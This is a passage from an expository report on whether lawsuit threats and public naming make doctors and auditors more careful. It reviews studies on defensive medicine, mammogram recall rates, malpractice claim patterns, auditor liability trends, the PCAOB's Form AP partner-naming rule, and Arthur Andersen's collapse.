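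The result is a little less damning than it looks. About 88 percent of MRI scans at these hospitals showed an abnormality, so a 36 percent rise in negative scans is only about 4 extra scans for every 100. If doctors had also found one more abnormality for every 100 scans, the number of positive scans would have risen by barely 1 percent, which Kim and Li might not have detected. They found the increase in negative scans only at hospitals that lost in court, whereas doctors in Fang and colleagues' study reacted to a suit regardless of the verdict. X-rays and CT scans, which are cheaper and more routine, did not change significantly.

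### Whether more spending prevents suits

Defensive practice makes sense for a doctor only if it reduces the risk of being accused of malpractice, and there is some evidence that it does. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* (Jena et al., 2015) examined 24,637 Florida doctors and more than 18 million hospital admissions. In six of seven specialties, doctors whose patients had higher hospital charges in one year were less likely to be accused of malpractice the next year. Among internists, the yearly risk was 1.5 percent in the lowest-spending fifth and 0.3 percent in the highest.

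Hospital charges were about $39,000 per admission for patients of the highest-spending internists and about $20,000 for patients of the lowest-spending. Doctors in the whole sample averaged about 119 admissions a year. At that volume, the difference would come to $2.3 million a year, for a 1.2-percentage-point lower chance of an accusation. Doctors don't pay these charges themselves, and hardly any would buy the protection if they had to.

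Jena and colleagues could not tell whether the spending was defensive. High spenders may have faced fewer claims because they prevented more injuries, or because their patients differed in ways the records did not capture. The study also compared different doctors, so it does not show that ordering more would make the same doctor less likely to be sued.

### Doctors who read scans and slides

Emergency doctors examine, treat and reassure patients, while radiologists reading mammograms and pathologists reading skin samples mostly decide whether something looks wrong. This makes these two specialists the closest medical equivalent to an auditor or an engineer checking drawings. Their legal risk is also particularly lopsided towards missed diagnoses. A missed melanoma is the most common reason for suing a pathologist, and a missed or late diagnosis of breast cancer is among the most frequent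 and expensive reasons for suing any doctor.

Elmore and colleagues surveyed 124 American radiologists who regularly read mammograms, according to RSNA's *Medical Malpractice Concerns Lead to More Breast Biopsies* (2005), a press release from a radiologists' society. Seventy-two percent said that worries about malpractice had moderately or greatly increased the number of further scans they recommended, and 59 percent said the same of biopsies. Related research found that a third of radiologists had considered giving up reading mammograms.

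Elmore and colleagues also had the radiologists' actual recall rates, the share of women they called back for more tests, which ranged from 1.8 to 26.2 percent. Radiologists who worried more did not recall more women, the trade news site AuntMinnie reported in *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*. Those who had faced a claim unrelated to mammograms recalled slightly fewer than those who had never faced one (8.9 against 11.2 percent).

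Either the radiologists exaggerated the effect of their fears, or nearly all of them were practising defensively, including those who said they were not worried. It is hard to tell which from a survey within one country. American radiologists recall far more women for further tests than radiologists elsewhere do, which fits the second explanation, but screening programmes also differ between countries in many other ways.

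Mammogram readers overestimated their risk of being sued. In 2006, they put their chance of a mammography suit within five years at 35 percent on average, but only 10 percent reported having faced such a claim, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists overestimate mammography malpractice risk*. A reader's threshold depends on the penalty she expects, so an overestimated risk of a lawsuit can lower it as much as a real one.

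Titus, Reisch and colleagues (2018), in *Malpractice Concerns, Defensive Medicine, and the Histopathology Diagnosis of Melanocytic Skin Lesions*, asked 207 American pathologists how worries about malpractice affected their diagnoses of moles and melanomas. Fifty-seven said the worries pushed them towards a more severe diagnosis, three said towards a less severe one, and the rest reported no influence. Just over half of the 207 also thought that pathologists in general were calling some benign samples melanoma.

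Ninety-five percent of them said that fear of malpractice led them to take at least one precaution, such as requesting a second opinion, cutting more slides from the sample or ordering special tests. Some of these precautions probably improve accuracy. A second pathologist may notice what the first overlooked, and extra slides provide more tissue to examine. But a more severe diagnosis adds no information, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery.

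Among pathologists with at least 20 years' experience of these samples, 11 percent reported being pushed towards more severe diagnoses, compared with 35 percent of the others. The experienced pathologists may have been more confident, or better at the job and so less often in doubt. Having been sued made no detectable difference, but only 12 of the pathologists had faced a suit over this kind of sample. All of these answers are self-reports, and the mammogram survey is a good reason to treat those with caution.

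### What a lower threshold buys

If fear does make radiologists recall more women, whether that is bad depends on how many extra cancers they find. Van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*. In 2019, 21 radiologists in the Dutch screening programme scored each mammogram for suspicion on a scale from −100 to 100 during their normal work. The researchers then waited to learn which women had cancer, including cancers that emerged over the next two years. Because every scan had a score, they could calculate which cancers the radiologists would have caught with a different recall threshold.

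The radiologists flagged 2.26 percent of 40,829 readings, caught 5.8 cancers per 1,000, and raised almost three false alarms for every cancer they caught. The table shows what would happen if they flagged more or fewer scans. False alarms are calculated from the published figures by counting every flag that is not a cancer.

| Change in share of scans flagged | Cancers caught per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans | False alarms for each cancer gained or lost |
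|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | −0.65 | −9.35 | 14 |
| 1 point higher | +0.29 | +9.71 | 33 |

So another percentage point of caution would flag 33 healthy women for each additional cancer found, more than ten times the current average, because radiologists have already flagged the most suspicious scans and the remaining ones look increasingly normal. These figures describe one radiologist's flags. Two radiologists read every Dutch mammogram and settle disagreements before recalling anyone, so the effect on final recalls would differ somewhat.

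A false alarm in screening brings anxiety and further tests, and may discourage a woman from coming back for her next screen. If missing a cancer is between about 14 and 33 times as bad as a false alarm, the Dutch radiologists' current rate of flagging is better than a rate one point higher or lower. If it is more than 33 times as bad, they should flag more. Many people would say it is, although some missed cancers will turn up at the next screen two years later, when treatment may still work.

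Extra caution was much more worthwhile when the Dutch screening programme recalled only 1 percent of women. A simulation published in 2005 found that radiologists could catch significantly more cancers with a limited increase in false alarms, and they were advised to recall about 2 percent. Advice based on measured results can set a sensible limit on recalls, whereas fear of a lawsuit encourages more recalls even beyond that limit.

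The best recall rate also varies between programmes. Van der Waal and colleagues cite two American estimates of it, 12 to 14 percent and 7 to 9 percent, and a reply to the second that proposed 3 to 4 percent for one centre. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the whole gap between American and Dutch recall rates as waste caused by litigation risk.

### Former clients of Arthur Andersen

Auditors rarely have such good information about their errors. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the accounting scandal at its client Enron, hundreds of companies needed new auditors. The firms that took them on had reason to be nervous because investors already distrusted anything Andersen had approved. In *After Enron*, Cahan and Zhang (2006) found that former Andersen clients reported lower abnormal accruals in 2002 than other clients of the large audit firms. They attributed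 the difference to new auditors demanding more conservative accounts because of the litigation risk.

Like other evidence from accruals, this could reflect either better auditing or general pessimism. The companies' managers also had their own reasons to look prudent that year.

If Andersen's threshold had been too high, some extra caution was probably worthwhile, as it was for Dutch radiologists who recalled too few women. But caution is easier to justify when someone can check a warning before acting on it. A recalled woman has more tests before anyone treats her for cancer. Investors who read unduly gloomy accounts usually have no way to check them, and may sell their shares for less than they are worth.

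## Why does the threat of a lawsuit often fail to reach the reviewer?

The threat of a lawsuit can make reviewers more diligent only if careless work makes a suit more likely and the reviewer loses something when sued. But most victims of careless work never sue, some people sue over good work, and someone other than the reviewer usually pays.

### Negligence without claims, and claims without negligence

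The best-known counts come from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined a random sample of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the patients' records with malpractice claims from across the state. Negligence had injured 280 of the patients, and 8 of those had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, these figures imply that 1.5 percent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. The estimate is rough because it rests on eight people, but even the top of its confidence interval is only 3.2 percent.

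Most claims in the sample did not match a negligent injury. According to *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, an article from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, the sample produced 51 claims. The study's reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of them and evidence of malpractice in only nine.

However, patients injured by negligence were roughly twelve times as likely to file a claim as the average patient, given that about 0.13 percent of all the patients filed one. Most claims still came from patients who had not been injured by negligence, because there were so many more of them.

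Sumner (2010) points out in *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* that patients often cannot tell whether anyone made a mistake, and that some file a claim just to find out. This helps explain why some patients harmed by a mistake never file a claim, and why others file one when no one made a mistake.

Insurers and courts then do a fair job of sorting the claims they receive. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had doctors read the files of 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The doctors found no injury in 37 of them. The table covers the 1,404 claims in which they found an injury and could judge whether a medical error caused it.

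| | Error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 889 | 515 |
| Ended in payment | 73% | 28% |
| Average payment | $521,560 | $313,205 |
| Patient won, if the case went to a verdict | 43% | 9% |

The doctors knew how each case had ended, which may have biased their judgment. They agreed only moderately about what counted as an error, and least about missed or late diagnoses. Radiologists and pathologists therefore have the least reason to expect a court to distinguish their good work from their bad work.

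Payment was also more common in this sample than elsewhere, probably because the injuries were unusually severe. Patients received money in 56 percent of the claims, compared with about a third in Maine and Missouri, according to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics.

Together, the two sets of figures imply that 1,000 negligent injuries lead to about 15 claims and 11 payments. Shavell's remedy for a low chance of liability is to raise damages enough to make up for the cases nobody brings. Here, that would mean multiplying damages by about 90, which would raise the average payment for an error to roughly $47 million.

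### Who pays

A doctor's insurer nearly always pays the damages. The insurer could then charge that doctor more, which is called experience rating, but malpractice premiums usually depend on specialty and location and seldom on the doctor's own record. If an insurer covers 1,000 surgeons and recovers a $500,000 payment by raising everyone's premium equally, the surgeon who made the mistake pays $500, the same as every other surgeon.

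Insurers have some reason not to rely on individual claims records. If every doctor had a 3 percent chance of a claim each year, about a quarter would face at least one within ten years through bad luck alone. Past claims do predict future ones, but Sumner attributes this largely to poor interpersonal skills. Sumner notes that in one specialty, board-certified doctors (those with an extra qualification) faced less discipline from their states than other doctors but just as many malpractice claims. A surcharge based on claims might therefore encourage doctors mainly to be more polite, and only incidentally to be more careful.

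When auditors are sued, the audit firm usually pays. In March 2026, Deloitte agreed to finalise a $34 million settlement with shareholders of Scana, an energy company that had abandoned a nuclear power project in South Carolina. It was one of the largest settlements in a class action against an auditor in a decade, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026). If a firm with 3,000 partners paid that amount from its profits and split the loss equally, each partner would lose about $11,000, including those who had never worked for the client. The firm decides whether to penalise the engagement partner further by cutting their pay or taking away clients.

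Payment also comes late. The Scana case took six years, and Scana had stopped construction in 2017. Class actions with accounting allegations that settled in 2025 took 4.1 years on average, the longest since 2015, according to Cornerstone Research's *Accounting Class Action Filings and Settlements*. In medicine, Studdert and colleagues found that claims ended an average of five years after the injury. By then an auditor may have retired or changed firms, and a doctor may no longer use the method that caused the injury.

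### Fewer suits against auditors

Shareholders have also become less likely to sue American auditors. For *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020) collected federal shareholder class actions filed between 1996 and June 2016.

| Suits filed | Auditors sued | Resolved suits in which the auditor paid | Total the auditors paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | 73 | 77% | $760 million |
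| 1999–2001 | 97 | 70% | $876 million |
| 2002–04 | 137 | 60% | $1,375 million |
| 2005–07 | 67 | 54% | $260 million |
| 2008–10 | 86 | 35% | $275 million |
| 2011–13 | 67 | 38% | $21 million |
| 2014–June 2016 | 13 | 33% | $1 million |

The last two rows may understate the payments, because 11 suits were still open and long cases tend to cost auditors more. In every period except the last, some settlements are also missing because the auditor's share was unknown. But the decline is too large for these gaps to explain.

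Between 2002 and 2015, auditors paid about $1.9 billion in these settlements, or about 1 percent of the $179 billion they earned in audit fees. That figure leaves out lawyers' fees and suits in state courts. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body with an interest in showing that the burden is heavy, estimated in 2008 that lawsuits cost audit firms 15 percent of their revenue.

Even a serious error that comes to light seldom leads to a suit against the auditor. Honigsberg and colleagues examined 793 restatements that each reduced a company's profit by at least 10 percent. Within a year, shareholders had sued the auditor in about 2 percent of cases and the company's managers in about 10 percent.

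Better auditing might explain part of the decline in suits, since severe restatements became less common. However, inspectors judged an average of 28.5 percent of inspected audits insufficient in 2011–16, up from 22 percent in 2005–10, and auditors became less likely to be sued even after a severe restatement.

Court rulings seem to be part of the reason. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held in Janus that only someone with "ultimate authority" over a statement can be liable for making it under the main anti-fraud rule. Investors could still sue an auditor over its own report, but no longer over accounts it had helped a client prepare. Courts in two regions had previously allowed such suits. Honigsberg and colleagues found that after the ruling, dismissals became more common and settlements smaller in those regions, relative to others. The comparison used fewer than 60 cases, but all four of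 its measures moved in auditors' favour.

The same rule does little to punish ordinary carelessness, since investors must show at least recklessness. An auditor who never checks the accounts may therefore be safer than one who checks them and stays silent about what they find. In one case, ZST Digital Networks had reported a profit to American regulators and a loss to Chinese ones. Investors argued that its auditor had been reckless to approve the American accounts, but the court found that they had not adequately alleged the required state of mind.

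More recent figures suggest the threat has stayed low. Investors filed 34 class actions with accounting allegations in 2025, down from 57 the year before and the fewest since Cornerstone Research began counting. These suits are only a rough guide to auditors' risk because they mostly target companies. Investors' lawyers also often use regulators' findings, which may become scarcer. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, brought no enforcement actions against audit firms in 2025, according to *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the U.S. Securities Laws* (Applefeld and Jensen, 2026). The PCAOB brought 40, down from 53.

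Auditors' liability under the 1933 Act, the stricter law on sales of new shares, has narrowed too, at least in the western states. A federal appeals court there ruled in 2025 that the Act's main liability provision does not make auditors strictly liable for a client's accounts. King & Spalding's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Review Ninth Circuit Decision Limiting Auditor Liability* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in May 2026.

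State courts, however, may make auditors easier to sue. In January 2026 a New York judge upheld an award of about $9 million to investors in a failed hedge fund, after arbitrators had found its auditor, BDO, negligent. BDO has appealed. If the award stands, it could help other investors sue auditors for ordinary negligence, and the legal test would then be much closer to whether the auditor was diligent.

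It is unclear whether investors lost much from the decline in suits. Pritchard (2005), in *The Irrational Auditor and Irrational Liability*, argued that less liability in some areas might produce equally accurate accounts at lower cost. The fall in severe restatements fits that view, but the inspection results do not.

### When good work is not a defence

Hindsight distorts audit trials too, because jurors already know that the company collapsed and may mistake an auditor's reasonable judgment for a blunder. Good work then protects auditors less than it should, so they have less incentive to do it.

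Peecher and Zhou, with colleagues, interviewed 39 lawyers, trial consultants and expert witnesses, who had worked on audit cases for an average of 31 years. Investors' lawyers said they tell a simple story, that the company lost millions and the auditor should have noticed. The defence has to teach the jury what an audit can and cannot detect. *Why Auditors Need to Think Like Litigators for Risk Management* (Peecher and Zhou, 2025) adds that the result depends partly on where the trial takes place. Federal judges tend to know more about business than state judges, and some jurors favour a local company over an outside audit firm.

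Malpractice verdicts are also unreliable. Sumner cites a review in which doctors lost 10 to 20 percent of trials when the evidence of negligence was weak, and only half when it was strong. A careful doctor is much safer in court than a careless one, but neither can be confident of the verdict.

Peecher and Zhou conclude that auditors underestimate their litigation risk because they do not understand what sways a case. Their interviews are better evidence of what happens during a suit than of how likely one is, and for many American auditors a suit has become quite unlikely. Doctors tend to overestimate their risk, like the mammogram readers who expected far more suits than they faced. In both professions, people may be responding to a risk very different from the one they actually face.

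Auditors who took the risk of a lawsuit more seriously would not necessarily find more errors. Peecher and Zhou suggest six steps, but only one, assessing risks beyond what auditing standards require, is clearly aimed at preventing errors. The others include thinking about the likely jury before accepting a client, writing audit files that a layperson could follow, and consulting trial experts.

### What a miss costs the reviewer

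Suppose a doctor's miss does $1 million of harm. The table uses a claim rate near the top of the New York estimate and the payment rate that Studdert and colleagues found for claims involving errors. Suppose also that higher premiums eventually recover 5 percent of the payment from the doctor, and that the doctor discounts money five years away by 5 percent a year.

| Step | Assumption | Expected cost |
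|---|---|---|
| Harm to the patient | | $1,000,000 |
| The patient makes a claim | 3% | $30,000 |
| The claim ends in full payment | 73% | $21,900 |
| The doctor bears part of it | 5% | $1,095 |
| The doctor pays five years later | 5% a year | about $860 |

If an extra hour of checking cuts the chance of this miss by one percentage point, it prevents $10,000 in expected harm but saves the doctor less than $9. A doctor whose time is worth $200 an hour would not spend the hour for that saving alone.

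These assumptions are debatable. People with very serious injuries are probably more likely to claim, which would raise the first percentage. An average also obscures the rare suit that ruins a defendant. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest audit firm in the United States, went bankrupt in 1990 because of lawsuits, and partners may worry more about such a disaster than its probability would justify. But even if the doctor's expected cost were ten times as high, the extra hour would save only $86.

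### What insurance does not cover

A suit also takes up a doctor's time, causes worry and damages the doctor's reputation. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* (Katz, 2019) describes lawsuits as among the largest sources of stress for doctors. Although a delayed payment matters less to the doctor, the delay prolongs the worry.

If being sued were as bad for the doctor as losing $100,000, a 3 percent chance of it would add $3,000 to the cost of the miss, over three times the financial part. The total would justify the extra hour of checking only if being sued felt as bad as losing at least about $640,000. Some doctors may well dread it that much, which would help explain why they react even to claims that end without payment.

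However, doctors suffer many of these personal burdens whether or not the claim is justified, so the burdens fall on careful doctors as well as careless ones. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, more than a third of the claims involved no error.

Doctors' fear of suits also depends little on the law where they work. Katz cites a survey in which 68 percent of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensively, compared with 64 percent in the five states with the lowest.

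Katz describes a doctor who in 2004 treated a man with back pain and an infected leg much as almost any other doctor would have. The man had an abscess near his spine, which left him paralysed, and he died nine months later. The case settled for $400,000. Six years after the first visit, the same doctor saw a patient with similar symptoms and ordered an MRI, almost entirely out of fear of another suit. The MRI showed an abscess, and the patient recovered well after surgery. The lawsuit probably helped that patient, but we can't tell from one success how many other frightened doctors ordered scans that found nothing.

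## Does naming the responsible auditor change the audit?

When shareholders sue over a bad audit, the audit firm usually pays, and the partner who led the work may lose very little. Publishing the partner's name costs little and exposes the partner to personal embarrassment over a bad audit, which insurance can't cover.

Supporters hoped that named partners would feel more accountable and take more care. They also expected investors, and the directors who hire auditors, to follow each partner's record and avoid partners whose clients repeatedly had to correct their accounts. Feeling accountable could affect a partner's next audit, but a useful record takes years to build and helps only if past failures predict future ones.

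### A signature or a filing

Sixteen of the twenty countries with the largest stock markets identify audit partners in some way, according to *What's in a Name?*, a working paper on American auditors by Abbott, Boland and colleagues. British partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In Taiwan, the accountants who sign are also personally liable.

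American audit partners sign only the firm's name. In 2009 the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, suggested that they sign their own, partly because it thought signing would itself make them more careful. An association of large investors agreed, but the audit firms argued that partners already cared about their reputations, and that a single name would give the false impression that one person had done the audit. Another paper called *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the dispute.

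Their most concrete objection was that naming partners could expose them to more legal liability. A company selling new shares must file its audit report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A partner named in that report might have to consent to its use and could then be liable under the stricter Securities Act of 1933. PwC warned that worried partners would hesitate to use their judgment, which would make audits more expensive but no better.

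The PCAOB made concessions in stages. In 2011 it proposed printing the partner's name in the audit report without a signature, and in 2015 it moved the name to a separate filing, Form AP. Rule 3211 requires audit firms to name the engagement partner on this form for every public company audit report issued since 31 January 2017. Firms can file it up to 35 days after the audit report. PCAOB board member Steven Harris would have preferred a signature and called the form a compromise.

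Most of the large firms thought Form AP carried much less legal risk. KPMG supported the aim of transparency but did not expect the form to make partners feel more accountable or to improve audits. If the form exposed partners to no additional liability, it gave them less reason to change how they worked.

Form AP does make partners easier to follow. The instructions in the PCAOB's *Form AP* require the firm to give each partner a ten-digit number, use it on every form, and never reassign it to anyone else. A partner who moves to another firm gets a new number, but the new firm has to list the old ones. The names on the forms can be inconsistent, however. Gow (2024), in *Missing Form APs?*, cites a Financial Times article which found that one auditor, Ben Borgers, had appeared under 14 different names, including "Ben F orgers".

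### An improvement that naming did not cause

In an early study, *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) found that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the first year of Form AP, and that auditors finished sooner. They concluded that the findings supported the PCAOB's reasons for the rule.

Cunningham and colleagues began with a similar comparison. They took companies whose auditors reported between 31 January and 29 June 2017 and compared each with itself a year earlier. Abnormal accruals fell, as did a score that estimates how likely a company's accounts are to contain a misstatement. Audit fees rose by almost 4 percent. The only sign of worse auditing was that auditors' opinions on companies' internal controls appeared to be wrong slightly more often. These changes alone do not show that naming made auditors stricter or more expensive.

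But they also used control groups. One consisted of companies whose auditors had reported in the seven months before the rule took effect. The partners on these audits did not yet have to be named, so the rule could not easily explain a change in their audits.

| Change from the previous year | Partner newly named | Partner not yet named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals, as a share of assets | −0.5 points | −0.5 points | 0 |
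| Misstatement score (1 is average) | −0.05 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Opinions on internal controls that look wrong | +1.6 points | +3.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Audit fees | +3.9% | +4.8% | −0.9 points |

Fees rose by 3.9 percent where partners were newly named and by 4.8 percent where they were still anonymous, so something other than naming was probably pushing up fees in both groups. The difference of 0.9 points is too small to distinguish from zero, and so is every other difference in the table. A researcher who looked only at the newly named partners might have credited the rise in their fees to naming.

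The mix of regulated industries differed between the two groups, but excluding those industries did not materially change the results. The other American control group consisted of large companies that had already introduced their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put the recording or transcript online. Cunningham and colleagues found 167 such companies in 2016, including Facebook and Yahoo, which let them compare audits from the same months. Naming again had no detectable effect on accruals, the misstatement score or opinions on internal controls, but this time fees rose about 4 percent more where the partner's name was new. A third comparison, with British listed companies, showed no effect on quality or fees, so the fee increase depends on the smallest of the three control groups.

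Only one of their nine measures of quality changed relative to the American control groups. Companies recorded bad news sooner relative to good news, the same conservatism that Heflin and colleagues found spreading through audit offices after lawsuits. This change suggests caution more than better checking, and accounting researchers disagree about whether the measure works.

Accruals did fall after partners were named at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of litigation, where a worried partner would sensibly spend extra time. The result appeared with both American control groups, but many of the same newly named partners were in both comparisons, so the second is only partly an independent test. Cunningham and colleagues also ran dozens of these subgroup tests, and a few would look significant by chance.

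All of this covers a single year. Restatements would have been a better measure, but companies announce them, on average, more than two years after the start of the period with the error.

### Signatures in Britain and the Netherlands

The best evidence that naming the auditor works comes from Britain. Carcello and Li (2013), whose results Cunningham and colleagues summarise, compared British companies one year before and after partners had to sign audit reports, using American and other European companies as controls. Audit quality and fees were both higher afterwards, and abnormal accruals fell by 4.1 percent of assets relative to the controls.

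An effect as large as Britain's would probably have been detected in the United States. When Cunningham and colleagues used a control group of companies that had already named their audit partners, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accruals ran from a fall of 1.9 percent of assets to a rise of 1.4 percent. Form AP may have had a modest effect on accruals, but it was probably less than half as large as the British one.

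A signature may matter more to a partner than an entry on a regulator's website. However, Blay and colleagues (2014) found no substantial change in audit quality when Dutch partners had to start signing. The British rule also took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. The comparison with foreign companies corrects for that only if the crisis affected their auditors in much the same way.

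British partners may also have been less accountable to begin with. Investors in Britain cannot bring class actions, whereas American partners already faced regular inspections and the threat of lawsuits. Frost (2019), in *Tracking "Bad Actor" Audit Engagement Partners*, reports that one Big 4 partner did not expect the new rule to change his audits, because his hand was already "almost shaking" when he signed the firm's name. But he was describing his own diligence, and inspectors were finding many deficient audits at the time.

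### Fewer warnings and fewer misses

Abbott and colleagues found a more promising effect on going-concern warnings. They studied 1,984 yearly observations of financially distressed American companies that had not previously received such a warning. After Form AP took effect, Big 4 auditors became less likely to give a first warning, but they also became less likely to miss companies that later failed.

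A higher threshold alone would have increased misses, so the Big 4 partners seem to have become better at telling which companies were in danger. The pattern is also the reverse of what Carcello and Santore (2015) predicted. In their theoretical model, a named partner gathers too much evidence and reports too cautiously because the partner personally bears reputational damage that the firm used to absorb.

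Abbott and colleagues found no change at smaller audit firms. This makes sense if naming caused the improvement, because small firms have so few partners that outsiders could often already work out who had led an audit.

But this evidence has the same weakness as the early results on fees and accruals, because it mainly compares the years before and after the rule. Around the same time, a new accounting standard began requiring managers to assess whether their company would survive. Cunningham and colleagues avoided studying going-concern opinions for that reason. Abbott and colleagues report that their results hold when they allow for factors the standard probably affected, though they caution that audits did not necessarily improve. Bankruptcies are also rare, which makes any miss rate uncertain.

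Two experiments found different effects from naming auditors. In an artificial market set up by Brown, Gissel and Vitalis (2018), named auditors reported more accurately and accepted riskier clients. Cianci and colleagues (2017) found that naming made partners more lenient about write-downs, apparently because it weakened their commitment to the profession. This resembles Sage and Underhill's worry that outside pressure can crowd out a professional's own motives.

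In an older experiment, also cited by Abbott and colleagues, Mayhew (2001) found that auditors worked harder to build a reputation when the market rewarded effort immediately than when the reward came late. This may help explain why going-concern opinions improved when accruals did not, since a bankruptcy exposes a missing warning within a year, while an accounting error can stay hidden for several.

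### Whether investors use the names

Investors seemed to ignore the names at first. In *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, Doxey, Lawson and colleagues (2021) found little sign of unusual trading, price movements or changes in trading costs after filings naming the partner in the first three years, even when the partner was linked to an earlier restatement.

Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson instead studied how investors react to new bad news about a partner (*Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). When one of a partner's clients announced a restatement, share returns at the partner's other clients were 0.86 percentage points lower than at other companies the news affected. That is $8.6 million for a company worth $1 billion. The reaction was stronger when the restatement was more severe, and when the other client was small, risky or less profitable.

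The two findings are compatible. A filing usually names a partner investors don't know, which gives them little reason to trade, whereas a restatement gives them a reason to look up the partner's other clients. However, a partner's clients may resemble one another in ways the researchers could not measure. If so, the restatement might have hurt the other clients' shares even if the partner had been anonymous. Aobdia also advises the PCAOB, which created the rule.

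Aobdia and colleagues (2015) found that share prices in Taiwan responded more strongly to profits that a high-quality partner had audited. But the partner's name appears inside the annual report, so investors may have been reacting to something else in it, as *The Value of Ex Ante Auditor Disclosure* points out.

People do look up American partners. The PCAOB runs a public search tool for Form AP. *Stakeholder Engagement with PCAOB Website Data* (Inget, Krupa and White, 2025) reports about 176,000 views of the tool's search pages in 2017 and 400,000 in 2020. Later totals are lower, but the archive stopped recording some searches in 2021. The counts include automated programs and the regulator's own staff, and leave out anyone who gets the data through a commercial provider, so they are a poor guide to how many investors are interested.

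Frost's sources said the names had sometimes led to votes against keeping a company's auditor. Such votes were still unusual, as average support for auditors in 2019 was around 98 percent. The directors who choose auditors may be a more important audience for the names. American audit partners must hand over each client after five years, so these directors regularly consider a new partner and can now check that person's other clients.

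### What a partner's record can reveal

Whether directors should rely on such a record depends on how well it predicts the partner's later work. The best evidence that it does is Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni's Swedish research, which found that partners who had made one kind of going-concern error tended to repeat it. Abbott and colleagues cite it as showing that partners have their own stable reporting styles. This stability makes a record useful to anyone choosing a partner, but it gives less support to the idea that naming partners makes them improve. Swedish auditors' errors persisted even though they sign their reports by name, although private companies have few outside readers to notice.

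A record based on restatements is also very noisy. Suppose that each partner leads three public company audits a year, and that 3 percent of an ordinary partner's audits are followed by a restatement, compared with 6 percent of a poor partner's. After five years, 37 percent of the ordinary partners will have at least one restatement, and 40 percent of the poor partners will have none. A director who rejected everyone with a restatement would turn away many ordinary partners and still hire many poor ones.

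Phillip Austin, who led BDO's audit practice in the United States, told Frost that a partner may have a restatement on record because that partner did the job well and uncovered the problem. If investors and directors treat every restatement as a failure, naming partners could give one who finds an old error a personal reason not to press the client to correct it.

### Form AP in 2025 and 2026

Naming the partner does not show how much work they did. The PCAOB tried to require more disclosure through new rules, which it sent to the SEC for approval in late 2024. For audits of larger public companies, the rules would have expanded Form AP and renamed it "Audit Participants and Metrics". According to the International Accounting Bulletin, the metrics covered how auditors divided their hours, how involved partners and managers were, their experience and training, staff retention, workload and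 past restatements. Hours and workload are much better indicators of diligence than a name, though a firm can record many hours of unproductive checking.

The PCAOB withdrew the rules on 11 February 2025. The accounting industry had widely opposed them, and the PCAOB wanted any final version to have the support of the SEC, which had changed greatly under the Trump administration (Bloomberg Government, *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support*, 2025). In June 2026 the PCAOB asked the public whether it should take up the idea again (Ho, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, 2026).

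By November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* agenda listed the metrics only as a research project. Staff planned to ask directors and investors which figures, if any, they would find useful. The agenda listed no plans to change or abolish Form AP, so American audit firms still have to name the partner who leads each audit, without that partner having to sign the audit report.

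## What did the collapses of Arthur Andersen and ChuoAoyama show about reputation?

Audit firms put their names on reports long before regulators considered publishing the partner's name, and investors know the firms far better than the partners. In theory, a firm's concern for its reputation could keep its auditors careful even without the threat of lawsuits. Investors can't see how thorough an audit was, so they judge it by the firm that did it. A company pays for an auditor that investors trust because their trust supports its share price and makes borrowing cheaper. After a scandal, the company has a reason to switch auditors, and the disgraced firm loses the fees.

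Leaving also has a cost. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, point out that the company has to find a new auditor, who then has to learn the business, and that auditors are scarce when many companies are looking at once. Suppose changing auditors costs $2 million, and investors value a company 1 percent lower if they distrust its auditor. A company worth $1 billion would gain $10 million by switching and should leave, while one worth $100 million would gain only $1 million and should stay. A scandal should therefore drive away mainly the clients with the most to lose from investors' distrust.

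In the United States, reputational pressure is hard to separate from the threat of lawsuits because investors also value an auditor as a source of compensation, as share prices after the StoneRidge ruling suggested. Claims from the victims of a scandal leave the audit firm less money to pay anyone else who might sue. If its other clients' shares fall, investors may have stopped believing the accounts, or they may only expect less compensation if they sue. For example, when lawsuits bankrupted Laventhol & Horwath in 1990, its clients' shares fell, and Skinner and Srinivasan note that both explanations fit.

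### Andersen after Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest audit firms, and it had been through several scandals before Enron. It eventually settled lawsuits over its audits of Waste Management for $27 million (including a $7 million fine in a settlement with the SEC), Sunbeam for $110 million and the Baptist Foundation of Arizona for $217 million. Andersen began to lose clients in 2000 and early 2001, according to research that Skinner and Srinivasan cite, but most stayed.

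Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. On 10 January 2002, its auditor, Andersen, admitted that employees had destroyed documents about the Enron audit. Prosecutors charged the firm itself with obstructing justice in March, a jury convicted it in June, and it gave up auditing public companies at the end of August. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, when Andersen no longer had an audit business. The court ruled that the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that anyone at Andersen knew they were doing wrong.

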